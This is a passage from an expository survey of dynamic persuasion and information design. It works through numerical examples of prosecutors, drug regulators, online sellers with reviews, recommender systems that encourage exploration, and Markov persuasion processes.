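Chen and Liu describe an equilibrium in which the supervisor instead tells students with low-value projects the truth at random moments between one year and 1.6 years. He does so just often enough that students who hear nothing are willing to continue. By 1.6 years he has told 61% of those with low-value projects. All the remaining students then stop, including those whose breakthrough would have been worth 3. At every moment the supervisor keeps the student barely willing to continue, as the drug company keeps the regulator barely willing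 to wait, so he has nothing left to offer as a reward for staying.

If the student starts with a belief of at least 0.22, she would continue to the supervisor's ideal date or beyond without any news. One message at the start is then enough, so the supervisor gains nothing by committing to future signals.

Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2023) show in *Keeping the Listener Engaged* that persuasion can fail completely when the sender also has to work to produce the evidence.

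### Replacing commitment with a track record

In the models so far, the sender could at least commit to today's signal. An online seller who describes his own goods cannot, but he may worry about his reviews. Best and Quigley ask how far this concern can substitute for commitment.

In one example, a seller meets a new customer in every period. A third of his goods are worth 3 to her, the rest are worth 1, and the price is 2. The seller earns 1 from each sale. If he could commit to a rule for recommending goods, he would recommend all the good items and half of the bad ones, and would sell two-thirds of the time. In a single meeting without commitment, the customer would ignore him because he could recommend any item regardless of its value.

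Now suppose that buyers leave accurate public reviews and that customers respond to a bad review by ignoring the seller for a while. If he is to lie about only half of his bad goods, he must be indifferent between lying and telling the truth about each one, so the punishment must cost him exactly the 1 that he gains from the lie. His average payoff is then 1/3, the same as if he always told the truth. An honest seller is never punished when reviews are accurate, but if they are right only 90% of the time, he sometimes will be, and the average payoff falls to 0.30.

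Best and Quigley prove that a patient sender generally gets as much from public reviews as from commitment only if the reviews are perfect and his best committed policy always sends the same message in the same state. Full disclosure meets the second condition, but the prosecutor's policy does not, because it sends one message for some innocent defendants and another for the rest.

They describe two ways around the problem. In the simpler one, the seller tosses a coin under a cup in front of the customer and looks at it without showing her. He recommends a bad item only if the coin shows heads. After buying, she lifts the cup and reports the result in her review. Future customers then punish him only if a bad review comes with tails, so he can lie on heads. If reviews are accurate, he gets the full 2/3.

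The other solution also works when reviews contain mistakes. A website shows customers only whether the seller's rating is good or bad. It keeps a good rating for a long run of sales, then counts the bad reviews and lowers the rating for a fixed time if there are too many. With enough reviews, the count is a reliable test of the seller's average behaviour, so he rarely fails it by accident. Customers must not know when the next count is due, because a seller with few bad reviews shortly before a count can safely recommend everything, and a customer who knew this would not listen to him. Without this knowledge, she responds to his average honesty. A patient seller can get as close as he likes to his payoff under commitment.

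Best and Quigley relate this to a 2002 rule that required American brokerages to publish the distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and stock prices began to respond more strongly to them. Both changes fit the model, but stock prices had also been falling for two years, which alone could have made brokers less enthusiastic.

### Counting messages

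*Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies a sender and receiver who interact repeatedly. The receiver never learns the state, so unlike a receiver with access to reviews, she cannot tell afterwards whether the sender was honest. The sender never learns what the receiver did, just as a doctor may not know whether a patient took the medicine. The receiver can check only how often the sender uses each message.

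In Jain's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One of the reforms is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if she is at least 75% sure that it is good. Whichever reform is good, the think tank gets 2 if she passes reform 2, 1 if she passes reform 1 and 0 if she does nothing. Under full commitment, it would recommend reform 2 two-thirds of the time, including every time that reform is good, and get 5/3 on average. With a single meeting and no commitment, it can get at most 1.

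Suppose they meet many times, and the lawmaker divides the meetings into long blocks. In each block she accepts exactly two-thirds of the recommendations as "reform 2" and the rest as "reform 1". Once a quota is full, she treats any further message of that kind as the other one. The think tank can then change only which meetings each reform passes in, not how often it passes. It does not care which meetings those are, so it is willing to give the advice it would have committed to. Its average payoff approaches 5/3.

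A sender who cares about the state gets only part of the benefit, because he can still gain by sending each message the required number of times but on the wrong occasions. Jain calls this partial commitment. If the state tends to persist, the receiver can sometimes do better by checking pairs of messages, such as by requiring the sender to repeat in every even period his message from the previous period. In one example, this raises the receiver's average payoff to 7/3, compared with at most 2 under quotas on single messages.

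Under the quotas, the think tank may use up its recommendations of reform 2 before a block ends, and the lawmaker must then pass reform 1 even when the evidence favours reform 2. This happens in only a small share of meetings, and Jain's solution concept, uniform equilibrium, allows such small departures from a player's best choice. Under the stricter concept of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the lawmaker would never pass a reform that she expected to be bad. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos showed in 2022 that, under this stricter concept, repetition without feedback gives a sender like the think tank no more than the 1 it could get from a single meeting when the state is drawn afresh each time.

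## Evidence that takes time to produce

Most senders in the last section could reveal the whole truth at any moment. A real prosecutor has to find witnesses and wait for laboratory results, so the judge's belief changes gradually. The outcome then depends on who can stop the process and how burdensome it is to continue.

### Influence from choosing when to stop

In the simplest case, the sender controls only when the evidence ends. Brocas and Carrillo study this case in *Influence through ignorance* (2007). An earlier version of the article, *A Theory of Influence* (2005), includes the example of a hiring committee chair who can let the discussion run or call a vote. The chair hears the same arguments as everyone else, so the others learn nothing from his decision to stop the discussion.

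Suppose he stops when the committee's belief that the candidate is good reaches either a low value L or a high value H. If the belief starts at p, it reaches H first with probability

(p − L)/(H − L),

because the average final belief must equal p. The accuracy of each argument does not appear in the formula. Weaker arguments take longer to move the belief to L or H, but they do not change the odds between the two. (Brocas and Carrillo assume that each piece of evidence is small, so the belief doesn't overshoot.)

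Suppose the committee initially believes that the candidate is good with probability 1/2. It offers a permanent job if this belief is at least 2/3, rejects the candidate if it is below 1/3, and offers a temporary contract in between. Whatever the candidate's quality, the chair gets 1 from a permanent job, y from a temporary contract and nothing from a rejection. He calls the vote at 2/3. At 1/3 he can call the vote and get y, or let the discussion continue, which gives the belief an even chance of reaching 2/3 before the committee becomes certain that the candidate is bad. He therefore calls the vote at 1/3 if y is above 1/2. In that case the committee, like the judge, gains nothing from what it hears.

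The sender has less influence if the receiver can find out the truth on her own. Suppose the judge can pay 0.2 to learn whether the defendant is guilty. She would then pay rather than convict at any belief between 0.5 and 0.8, so the prosecutor has to continue until her belief is 0.8 or 0. He gets a conviction 37.5% of the time instead of 60%, and she reaches the right verdict 92.5% of the time instead of 70%, without ever paying. Brocas and Carrillo prove that this pattern holds generally when the price is low enough to matter, and that the sender's advantage disappears only when the price falls to zero. According to USC, the published article adds that competition between sources of information also weakens the sender's influence and can remove it.

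### Who decides that the evidence is enough

The sender in Brocas and Carrillo's model gets evidence for free. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a drug company that pays for its trials and a regulator who sees all the results. It compares three arrangements that roughly follow the history of American drug regulation. At first, companies decided when to bring a drug to market, and doctors could only accept or reject it. A 1938 law let the Food and Drug Administration ask for more evidence, and amendments in 1962 let it set standards before the research began.

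In the model, the evidence is a running total that fluctuates at random around a trend, which is upward for a good drug and downward for a bad one. The signal-to-noise ratio is the difference between the two trends divided by the volatility. If this ratio is 1 when time is measured in years, someone who starts at even odds and sees a year of results will correctly guess whether the drug is good 69% of the time.

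Suppose the ratio is 1, the drug is good with probability 0.3, and approval is worth 1 to the company. Approval is worth 1 to the regulator if the drug is good and −1 if it is bad. Trials cost the company 0.1 a year, and both sides discount at 10% a year. The model's equations then give the following results.

| arrangement | company gives up at | regulator approves at | chance of approval | company's payoff | regulator's payoff |
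|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| company applies once, at a time it chooses | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0 |
| regulator can always ask for more | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| regulator commits to a standard in advance | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A regulator who can ask for more evidence keeps asking well past 0.50, because she does not pay for the trials. The company then needs more evidence to win approval, so it gives up earlier on drugs that start badly. If the regulator can commit to a standard, she chooses a lower one. Lowering it slightly from 0.86 has almost no direct effect on her payoff, and it persuades the company to keep testing longer, so both sides gain. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides always do at least as well when the regulator can commit as when she can only ask for more evidence.

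The sum of the company's and the regulator's payoffs is highest when the company decides, but this ranking depends on the costs. If trials were free and nobody discounted future payoffs, a company in control would get approval 60% of the time, as in the prosecutor's best investigation, and too many bad drugs would reach patients. The company would not need to commit to anything, just as the prosecutor did not need to promise to stop testing. In that case, a regulator who could commit would get full information. Henry and Ottaviani find that costly trials and impatience tend to reverse the ranking, because the company abandons too many good drugs when the regulator is strict.

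The regulator in the table can commit only to a fixed standard. Henry and Ottaviani report that McClellan removed this limit and found a better policy, in which the regulator lowers the standard if the evidence turns bad so that the company keeps testing.

### A receiver who can walk away

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the regulator can approve a drug only when the company applies, and she loses from waiting only through discounting. In Che and colleagues' model, the receiver can act at any moment, and she and the sender each bear a cost c per unit of time while evidence is produced. Neither the sender nor the receiver can commit to future actions.

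The sender chooses what kind of evidence to look for. News that would move the belief from p to q arrives at rate

λp(1 − p)/|q − p|,

where λ measures how fast he can work, so more decisive news is rarer. If λ is 1 and the judge's belief in guilt is 0.3, evidence that raises it to 0.5 arrives at a rate of 1.05, and proof of guilt at a rate of 0.3.

Persuasion can fail completely, however small c is. Suppose the judge expects to hear nothing worth waiting for and is about to acquit. The prosecutor has only an instant to change her mind, so he looks for the evidence most likely to arrive in that instant among the kinds that would lead her to convict. That evidence raises her belief to exactly 0.5, where she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. It therefore has no value to her, and she is right not to wait for it.

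There are also equilibria in which she listens. Suppose she expects him to look only for proof of innocence and to continue until her belief reaches 0.6. If he finds none, her belief climbs from 0.3 to 0.6 in 1.25 units of time. She convicts half the time, and 80% of her verdicts are right, compared with 70% if she acquits at once. If c is 0.05, her expected listening cost is 0.044, so she waits.

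When her belief passes 0.5, the prosecutor would like to stop and ask for a verdict. But if he pauses, she waits instead of convicting, because she expects him to start again in a moment. Her expectation means he can get a conviction only by continuing until her belief reaches 0.6, so he does.

Che and colleagues prove that, as c shrinks towards zero, any target between 0.5 and 1, not just 0.6, can occur in equilibrium. A target just above 0.5 gives the prosecutor nearly his best single-message result, with convictions about 60% of the time. A target close to 1 is nearly full disclosure, with convictions about 30% of the time. Unless persuasion collapses completely, he never does much worse than under full disclosure, because a judge who is willing to wait at all will wait while the prosecutor reveals everything, which costs the prosecutor at most 2c/λ on average.

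The listening equilibria depend on seemingly minor details. If both sides know the final deadline, the prosecutor has no reason to continue past 0.5 at the last moment, and the argument unravels back to the start. A random deadline does not cause this unraveling. The argument also fails if there is any chance that the prosecutor runs out of evidence without the judge noticing, because he could then stop at 0.5 and she could not tell whether he had paused or run out.

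The best kind of evidence for the sender to seek depends on the receiver's belief. If he gains more from persuasion than the receiver does and the target is below about 0.94, he looks only for proof against his own case, as the prosecutor did. Che and colleagues compare this to a salesperson who rules out a possible defect. If the target is higher, this method takes too long when her belief is well below it, so he looks for news that would raise her belief to the target in one jump. Her confidence falls while he finds none. He may switch to looking equally for good and bad news, which keeps her belief constant until he finds decisive evidence.

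These results differ from Henry and Ottaviani's because of what each side can do while the other waits. Che and colleagues point out that if the regulator could reject a drug at any time and waiting had a cost, she would reject it at once under the first arrangement in the table, because she gains nothing from the trials. Under the second, the company cannot pause without abandoning the drug, so the regulator can force it to continue. If it could pause, that model too would have many equilibria.

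### Slow evidence and a receiver who keeps acting

A slow sender also faces a different choice when he earns something from each of the receiver's repeated actions. In *Slow persuasion*, Escudé and Sinander (2023) study a sender who can produce evidence for free, but only up to a maximum speed. The receiver acts in every period on her current belief.

In their main example, the receiver can be thought of as an investor and the sender as the managers of a firm. Each period in which she invests costs her 2 and the managers 1, and brings each side 3 if the project is good. She invests if she thinks the probability that the project is good is at least 2/3. If evidence were instantaneous, the managers would reveal everything, because they also lose from a bad project. At a belief of 2/3, full disclosure would be worth 2/3 × (3 − 1) ≈ 1.33 per period to them.

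With slow evidence, the managers have to decide whether to stop gathering it when the investor's belief reaches 2/3. If they stop, she invests forever, and they get 1 per period. If they continue, her belief may fall below 2/3, and she would then stop investing while they gathered more evidence. In this example, they continue if the square of the signal-to-noise ratio is at least 4.5 times their discount rate. With a ratio of 1 per year, managers who discount at 10% continue and get 1.12, while those who discount at more than 22% stop.

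Slower evidence therefore both delays the receiver's learning and reduces how much they ever learn. Escudé and Sinander prove this for any preferences when there are two states. They also show that the sender's value approaches the concavification as the maximum speed rises. As the maximum speed falls toward zero, the amount the sender eventually reveals does not always shrink to zero. If the investor's belief starts at 1/2, the managers keep revealing evidence until that belief reaches 0 or 2/3, however slow the evidence is.

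The same tension arises between people who want the same things and disagree only about the facts. Suppose the action costs each of them 1, and the managers start with a belief of 1/2 and the investor with 1/5. Evidence that brings the managers to 2/3 brings her to 1/3, where she is just willing to invest. The managers' problem is then the same as before, and impatient managers stop there. If evidence were instantaneous, they would reveal everything, because an investor who knew the truth would do exactly what they wanted. Escudé and Sinander suggest that aligning everyone's interests through contracts may therefore not be enough to make an organisation gather evidence.

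Promises about future evidence do not help this sender, just as they do not help the short-sighted investor's adviser. Escudé and Sinander contrast this with models in which the receiver ends the game, where such promises do help. In one of these, from a 2021 paper by Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, the receiver also gets outside news and can stop listening at any time. The sender can design any signal at any moment but cannot control the outside news.

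The courtroom example illustrates how outside news limits a sender. Suppose the press uncovers the truth at a rate of 10% a month, and each month of waiting lowers the judge's payoff by 0.02. Waiting for the press would lower her payoff by 0.2 on average, so she will convict at once only if her belief is at least 0.8. The prosecutor is in the same position as when the judge could buy the truth for 0.2, and he gets an immediate conviction 37.5% of the time even if he can run any investigation instantly.

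### Hiding nothing and choosing when to stop

Brocas and Carrillo's sender has to show the receiver everything. In *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026) give conditions under which a sender does no better if he can also blur the evidence, delay it or release it in batches. Their evidence is the fluctuating total from Henry and Ottaviani's model. The sender sees it as it arrives, commits to a reporting rule and chooses when to stop, and then the receiver acts. Each further unit of time reduces the sender's payoff by at least as much as the one before.

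They begin with the average time a sender needs to produce a given lottery over final beliefs. Define

Ψ(p) = (2p − 1) ln[p/(1 − p)],

which is 0 at a belief of 1/2 and grows without limit as the belief approaches 0 or 1. If the receiver sees everything, Ψ rises on average by half the square of the signal-to-noise ratio κ per unit of time, whatever her current belief. The expected time is therefore

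(2/κ²) × [average of Ψ at the final beliefs − Ψ at the prior].

Suppose the prior is 0.3, κ is 1, the receiver approves at 0.5, and the sender abandons the attempt at 0.1. The chance of approval is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5. Ψ is 0 at 0.5, 1.758 at 0.1 and 0.339 at the prior. The expected time is 2 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.758 − 0.339) = 1.08. The sender can raise the chance of approval by persisting for longer:

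| sender abandons at | chance of approval | expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 1.68 |
| 0.01 | 0.59 | 3.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.60 (0.599) | 4.85 |

The static optimum of 0.6 requires the receiver to be certain after bad news. This kind of evidence never makes her certain, so the sender would need unlimited time to reach the optimum. (Che and colleagues' prosecutor can reach it in finite time because he can find conclusive proof.) If each unit of time costs the sender 0.14 and approval is worth 1, he does best to give up when her belief falls to about 0.1.

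Urgun and Whitmeyer prove that blurring or delaying the evidence cannot produce the same distribution of final beliefs in less time on average than showing all of it as it arrives. The sender therefore gains nothing from blurring or delaying if each unit of delay is equally bad. If later delay is worse, the sender also wants to avoid occasional very long waits. Among all rules that produce a given distribution of final beliefs, with or without blurring, one that shows everything and stops at each belief only after a certain date has the least spread-out stopping time.

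This last step assumes what Urgun and Whitmeyer call clock domination. At every date, the receiver's belief must be one that a fully informed observer could have reached by then, along a single path of beliefs. The sender may withhold information and release it later, but the receiver can never learn faster than under full transparency.

A sender who breaks this condition can gain from hiding evidence. In their example, the prior is 1/2, the receiver approves at a belief just under 2/3, and a year of evidence lets an observer guess the state correctly two-thirds of the time. Delay does no harm in the first year and a great deal soon after. If the sender shows everything, the receiver's belief reaches the threshold within the year about 43% of the time. If he says nothing for a year and then reports only which state the evidence favours, her belief moves to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability,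 so he succeeds half the time. The report combines strong and weak favourable evidence in one message, as the prosecutor's "guilty" does with guilty and innocent defendants.

Urgun and Whitmeyer regard releases that break the condition as pathological, but some common practices break it, such as a trial that ends on a fixed date and publishes only "passed" or "failed". On that date, a fully informed observer's belief might still be somewhere between the two published beliefs, so no path could be guaranteed to reach either one in time. Their theorem fits a sender who publishes results as they come in better than one who publishes a verdict at the end.

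The result still holds when delay also hurts the receiver and she can act whenever she likes, but it needs a somewhat stronger condition. The sender may pause, but he may not save up evidence and release it faster than it first arrived. For every equilibrium that meets this condition, there is another in which he shows everything until a stopping date. The second equilibrium has the same distribution of final beliefs, takes no longer, and leaves neither side worse off. *Persuading while Learning* also finds that a sufficiently impatient sender whose own belief follows a random walk does best with full transparency until the receiver adopts a product.

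## Receivers who arrive one after another

A sender such as a travel site or navigation app gets much of its evidence from its own users, so what one user tries affects what it can tell the next. Each user chooses once and picks whatever looks best for her at the time, so an option that looks slightly worse may never be tried, even if it is better. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) surveys models of a sender who wants the users as a group to do well and can influence them only through what it tells them.

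### Two options and a line of users

*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) started this literature. In its example, option A pays some fixed amount between −1 and 5, with every value equally likely, and option B pays some fixed amount between −5 and 5. Everyone who takes an option gets the same payoff, so one try reveals it. Only the sender sees the results, but the receivers know their place in line and the sender's policy.

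The first user takes A, which pays 2 on average, while B pays 0 on average. If the sender publishes the first user's payoff, the second user tries B only if A paid less than 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise everyone keeps taking A. If A paid 0.5, for example, B would be better 45% of the time, but nobody would try it to find out.

Suppose instead that the sender hides the result and recommends B to the second user whenever A paid 1 or less. When she hears "B", she knows only that A paid between −1 and 1, so she expects an average of 0 from either option and is willing to try B. The chance that B is tried doubles to one in three. Like the prosecutor, the sender pools cases in which the user would want B with cases in which she would not.

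The third user has a better reason to follow the advice, because the second user may already have tried B and found it superior. The sender can therefore recommend B to her in two cases: when B has beaten A, and when A paid between 1 and some limit c and nobody has tried B yet. If A paid a, B beats it by (5 − a)²/20 on average, counting 0 when it does not. Her expected gain from the first case is

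∫ (5 − a)²/20 × (1/6) da, for a from −1 to 1, which is 0.42.

In the second case she gives up A's payoff for an option worth 0 on average, so her expected loss is

∫ a × (1/6) da, for a from 1 to c, which is (c² − 1)/12.

She obeys as long as the gain is at least as large as the loss, so c can be as high as 2.46. (Kremer and colleagues print 3.23, because their calculation leaves out the even chance that B turned out worse than A for the second user. Hörner and Skrzypacz give 2.33, which does not solve the equation either.) Repeating the calculation for later users, when many more will follow, gives these limits:

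| user | is the first to try B if A paid | chance that somebody has tried B by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 to 2.46 | 58% |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 | 76% |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 | 91% |
| 6 | 4.45 to 5 | 100% |

The early users do worse under this policy than they would if the sender published everything. Users 2 to 5 average 2, the same as they would get by taking A without any advice. User 6 averages 2.17, and everyone after her gets the better option, worth 2.60 on average. If the sender published everything, user 2 would average 2.08 and all later users 2.25.

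Kremer and colleagues prove that a policy of this form, with limits that rise along the line, is optimal. Each user will accept only a limited expected loss, so the sender should recommend B first in the cases where A's reward was lowest. Trying B has the smallest expected loss in those cases, and B is most likely to be better than A, which gives later users more reason to trust the advice. The number of users who have to experiment does not depend on the length of the line. In the example, the total expected loss left after user 2 is 2, and each later user can accept at least 0.42, so five more users are always enough. The average loss per user, relative to what a sender who could give orders would achieve, therefore falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of users.

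When there are few users, some experiments are not worth making. With ten users, no one tries B if A's payoff was above 2.39. At a payoff of 2.39, the third user would lose 2.39 by trying B, and the seven users after her would gain 0.34 each, which only just covers her loss.

The scheme also requires uncertainty about A's payoff. If it were always between 1 and 3, even A's worst result would beat B's average, and no message could persuade anyone to try B. The sender benefits when users have no idea of their place in line, because each one then wants the policy that is best for the average user, and the sender can reach the best possible total. Kremer and colleagues think it more realistic that drivers know whether they are travelling before, during or after the rush hour. In that case, only the first driver in each period experiments. Waze, the navigation company, faces this problem. Its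 president has said that it sometimes sends a driver down a route because it has no information about that route.

### Over-recommending at a limited rate

One person's trial of a product often reveals little, because few people report what they thought. Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, study a film that is either good, worth 1 to each viewer, or bad, worth 0. Users arrive continuously. If the film is good, feedback confirms this at a random date, which comes sooner on average when more people watch. The sender's own research may also confirm it. Nothing proves that the film is bad, but the sender grows more pessimistic while no confirmation arrives.

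Suppose that the film is good with probability 1/2 and that watching costs 2/3 in time. Nobody would watch it unprompted. Once good news arrives, the sender recommends the film to everyone. Until then it can recommend the film to a randomly chosen fraction of users, which Che and Hörner call spam. Users cannot tell spam from a real recommendation, but they know how much of it to expect. If p₀ is the prior, c the cost and p the sender's belief after hearing nothing, the largest fraction it can spam without losing their trust is

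(1 − c)(p₀ − p) / [(1 − p₀)(c − p)].

At the release date p equals p₀ and the limit is zero, because no news can have arrived yet, so any recommendation must be spam. Suppose the sender's belief has since fallen to 0.4. Users then think there is a 1/6 chance that good news has come, since 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0.4 = 0.5. By the formula, the sender can spam a quarter of them. A user who gets a recommendation believes the film is good with probability 2/3, which is just enough for her to watch.

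If users obeyed orders, the sender would do best to have everybody watch from the start until its belief fell far enough. Because users are sceptical, spam instead starts at zero, increases and then ends abruptly. Che and Hörner show that it ends at the same belief in both cases, because at that belief one more viewer brings the same expected loss and the same information whether or not the sender needs users' trust.

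Suppose viewers would confirm a good film at a rate of 0.8 a month if everyone watched, research would confirm it at 0.2 a month, and the discount rate is 10% a month. The sender gives up on the film when its belief that the film is good falls to 0.35. This takes 0.6 months if the sender can order users to watch and 1.8 months if users must trust its recommendations. In the second case, the sender is spamming 31% of users by the time it gives up, and it has identified 45% of good films, compared with 30% from research alone over the same period.

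Research here both finds good films and makes spam believable. Without it, no news could arrive, so users would ignore every recommendation and nobody would watch. Che and Hörner give the example of Pandora, a music service that hires musicologists to classify songs.

If everyone can see the recommendations, as with published ratings, spamming only a fraction of users would reveal that the sender has no good news. The sender does best by picking a random date on which it acts as if good news had arrived and recommends the film to everyone. If no news comes within a certain time, it admits this and stops recommending the film.

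These models assume that the sender cares about all users, early and late. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a 2016 paper by He in which platforms compete. When users know whether they are early, a platform can attract the early ones by recommending what is best for them now, and the data from those users help it attract others later.

### What obedience costs when results are noisy

If an option's payoff varies from user to user, the sender needs many tries even when users obey. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines, and measure success by regret. For two options with average payoffs μ₁ and μ₂, regret after T users is

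R(T) = T × max(μ₁, μ₂) − E[total payoff].

According to Slivkins, the best algorithms have regret of about √T over T users in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithms, and about log T if there is a clear gap between the options. An algorithm that fixes its experiments in advance has regret of about T^(2/3). With a million users, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. Kremer and colleagues' policy for noisy results gives everyone in a large block of users the same advice, and its regret is also of order T^(2/3).

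Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, closed this gap with an algorithm whose recommendations users are willing to follow and whose regret grows at the best possible rate. They also showed how to convert any bandit algorithm into one that users are willing to follow, while increasing its regret by only a constant factor.

The conversion hides each experiment among ordinary recommendations. In the example with options A and B, after the second user has chosen, the advice "B" has an expected gain of 0.42 if the sender recommends whatever looks best. Suppose the sender keeps doing this for seven users in every eight, but tells the other one, picked at random, to take whatever the algorithm would try. The worst algorithm would choose B exactly when A was better, at an average loss of 2.60. A user who hears "B" does not know whether she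 is the experiment, so she weighs a possible loss of 2.60/8 = 0.33 against a possible gain of 0.42 × 7/8 = 0.37, and follows the advice. The seven others do at least as well on average as the algorithm would have done for them, so the group of eight loses at most eight times as much as the algorithm loses in one step.

This constant can be very large if users are nearly sure that one option is worse. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (2020) shows that the loss from incentivizing exploration comes mostly at the start. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, is obedient without changes once the sender has enough data on every option. The number of users needed to collect those data typically grows moderately with the number of options and exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs. *Bayesian Exploration* (2016)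 extends the approach to several users who arrive together and affect each other's payoffs, so each round is itself a persuasion problem with several receivers.

These schemes require users to know the sender's policy and reason correctly about it. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018), the sender shows each user the actual results of some earlier users, selected in advance, so users need only read the data sensibly. Early users form separate small groups that see only their own group's results. In some groups the favourite does badly by chance, so their members try the alternative. Later users see the results of many groups together. With enough such layers, regret again grows at the best rate.

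Recommendations can fail when users have sources that the sender cannot see. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, give an example in which option A yields a reward between 0 and 1, and option B yields 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Each user has an even chance of privately seeing the whole history. A user who has seen A yield 0.5 will not try B. The sender cannot tell who has seen it, so the only advice that everyone will follow is A. Each user then loses 0.2 on average compared with choosing the better option, no matter how many users arrive. If the sender knew which users were informed, it could give them the advice they wanted and experiment with the rest.

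Chakarov and colleagues prove that richer messages can still keep regret from growing in proportion to the number of users in this example. The usual argument that recommendations are enough does not apply, because it requires the sender to know, or be able to ask, what the receiver has learned. In other examples with private sources, no type of message helps.

### A sender who learns in private

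In *Persuading while Learning*, the sender learns over time, regardless of what the receivers do. For example, a government gets research results on a new vaccine and wants people to take it early, even if it works only moderately well. One buyer arrives in each period, sees all past announcements, and adopts the product if she thinks the probability that its quality is high is at least some threshold. The sender commits to a disclosure policy in advance. Once a buyer adopts, the sender can stop making announcements, and all later buyers will adopt too because they know what she knew. The sender therefore only has to decide when to first recommend adoption, and its average private belief at that moment must equal the threshold.

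In one example from the paper, there are two periods, the prior is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.72. The sender's first test is right 75% of the time and its second 80%. If the sender recommends adoption as often as it can in the first period, it succeeds 53% of the time but then cannot persuade the second buyer. If it waits and uses both results, it succeeds 64% of the time. If adoption in the second period is worth 0.9 times as much as in the first, acting at once yields 0.53 and waiting yields 0.57, but a mixture, with a 33% chance of adoption in the first period and 29% in the second, yields 0.59.

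The sender's best policy is to recommend adoption in each period when its private belief lies in an interval around the threshold. Suppose that its belief after the first period is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.75. To persuade the first buyer as often as possible, the sender recommends adoption whenever its belief is above 0.5. To persuade her only 20% of the time, it recommends adoption when its belief is between 0.65 and 0.85. It then withholds the recommendation even when it is almost sure that the product is good. Those high beliefs are the most useful to save, because in the next period the sender can pool each of them with several lower ones.

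The proof requires that a sender who is better informed today will still be better informed tomorrow. This holds when the tests are independent of one another given the product's quality. It can fail when tomorrow's evidence will settle only the middling cases, because the sender then does better to save those cases for tomorrow and use the extreme ones today.

The sender can gain from waiting only if it will learn something tomorrow but is not certain to learn the truth. If it is certain to learn the truth, it can persuade as many buyers as possible today and still reach the same total chance of adoption by the end of tomorrow as it would by waiting, which is two-thirds in this example.

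Full transparency is best when the sender is impatient enough and the sender's belief follows a random walk, moving each period to the next higher or lower value in a fixed list. If the values are equally spaced and the threshold is one of them, the sender is impatient enough when a payoff next period is worth at most half as much as the same payoff today. If the belief instead moves with test results that are each right 70% of the time, and the threshold is 1/2, this limit is 0.58 rather than one half. With 90% accuracy, it is 0.82.

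An impatient sender recommends adoption as soon as it can. Its belief rises one step at a time and reaches the threshold before exceeding it, so the sender has no beliefs above the threshold to pool with weaker ones. Adoption happens when it would if the sender published every result. If the threshold lies between two steps, the sender publishes every result until one more favourable result would take its belief past the threshold. If the next result is unfavourable, the sender sometimes announces "adopt" anyway.

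Nobody knows whether a patient sender who starts with no private information should do the same, but one who starts with some sometimes should not. Suppose the sender is either certain that the product is good or has a belief two steps below the threshold, and that the steps are small. If it acts at once, it can pool each certain case with a limited number of doubtful ones. If it waits a period, half of the doubtful cases move to one step below the threshold, and each certain case can then be pooled with twice as many of them. *Persuading while Learning* proves that on an evenly spaced ladder of beliefs with small enough steps, waiting can be better whenever the sender values next period's payoff at more than about 0.71 of today's. Renault and colleagues' greedy adviser likewise used his few good ventures too early.

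## Computing and learning the best policy

When users try a hotel, a travel site learns more about it, but the next user faces the same choice of hotels. Often a choice also changes the situation. For example, once an advertiser buys the last slot on a page, the next advertiser can't buy one there. Computer scientists model such problems as Markov decision processes, in which the current situation and the action taken determine both the payoffs and the chances of each next situation. For persuasion, they study how fast a computer can find the sender's best policy and how much a sender loses while it learns the facts it needs.

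### Persuasion when actions change the situation

*Sequential Information Design* by Jibang Wu, Zixuan Zhang and colleagues (2022), which has the same title as Doval and Ely's paper, defines the Markov persuasion process. The process runs for H steps, and a new receiver arrives at each one. Everybody sees the current situation s, but only the sender sees the state ω, which nature draws afresh at each step from a known prior μ. The receiver takes an action a, gets payoff u(s, ω, a) and leaves. The sender gets payoff v(s, ω, a), and the next situation depends on s, ω and a.

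Let π(a | s, ω) be the chance that the sender recommends a. Each receiver looks only at the present, so obedience is the static condition, applied in every situation:

Σ μ(ω) π(a | s, ω) [u(s, ω, a) − u(s, ω, a′)] ≥ 0 for every a and a′,

where the sum runs over the states ω. The sender's future enters only through its own payoff. Working back from the last step, let

Q(s, ω, a) = v(s, ω, a) + the expected value V of the next situation,

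V(s) = the largest average of Q(s, ω, a) that an obedient rule π can achieve.

Each step is therefore the prosecutor's linear program with Q in place of v, and a computer can solve the steps one at a time.

Suppose a page has one slot left and two advertisers arrive in turn. The audience suits each of them with probability 0.3. An advertiser who buys the slot gains 1 if the audience suits it and loses 1 otherwise. The platform earns 1 by selling to the first advertiser and 2 by selling to the second. The prosecutor's signal would sell the slot to the second advertiser 60% of the time, so an unsold slot is worth 1.2 in expectation. Since a sale to the first advertiser earns only 1, the platform should tell that advertiser nothing. The greedy policy would use the prosecutor's signal on the first advertiser too, and earn 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.08 in expectation.

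### Why a forward-looking receiver makes the problem hard

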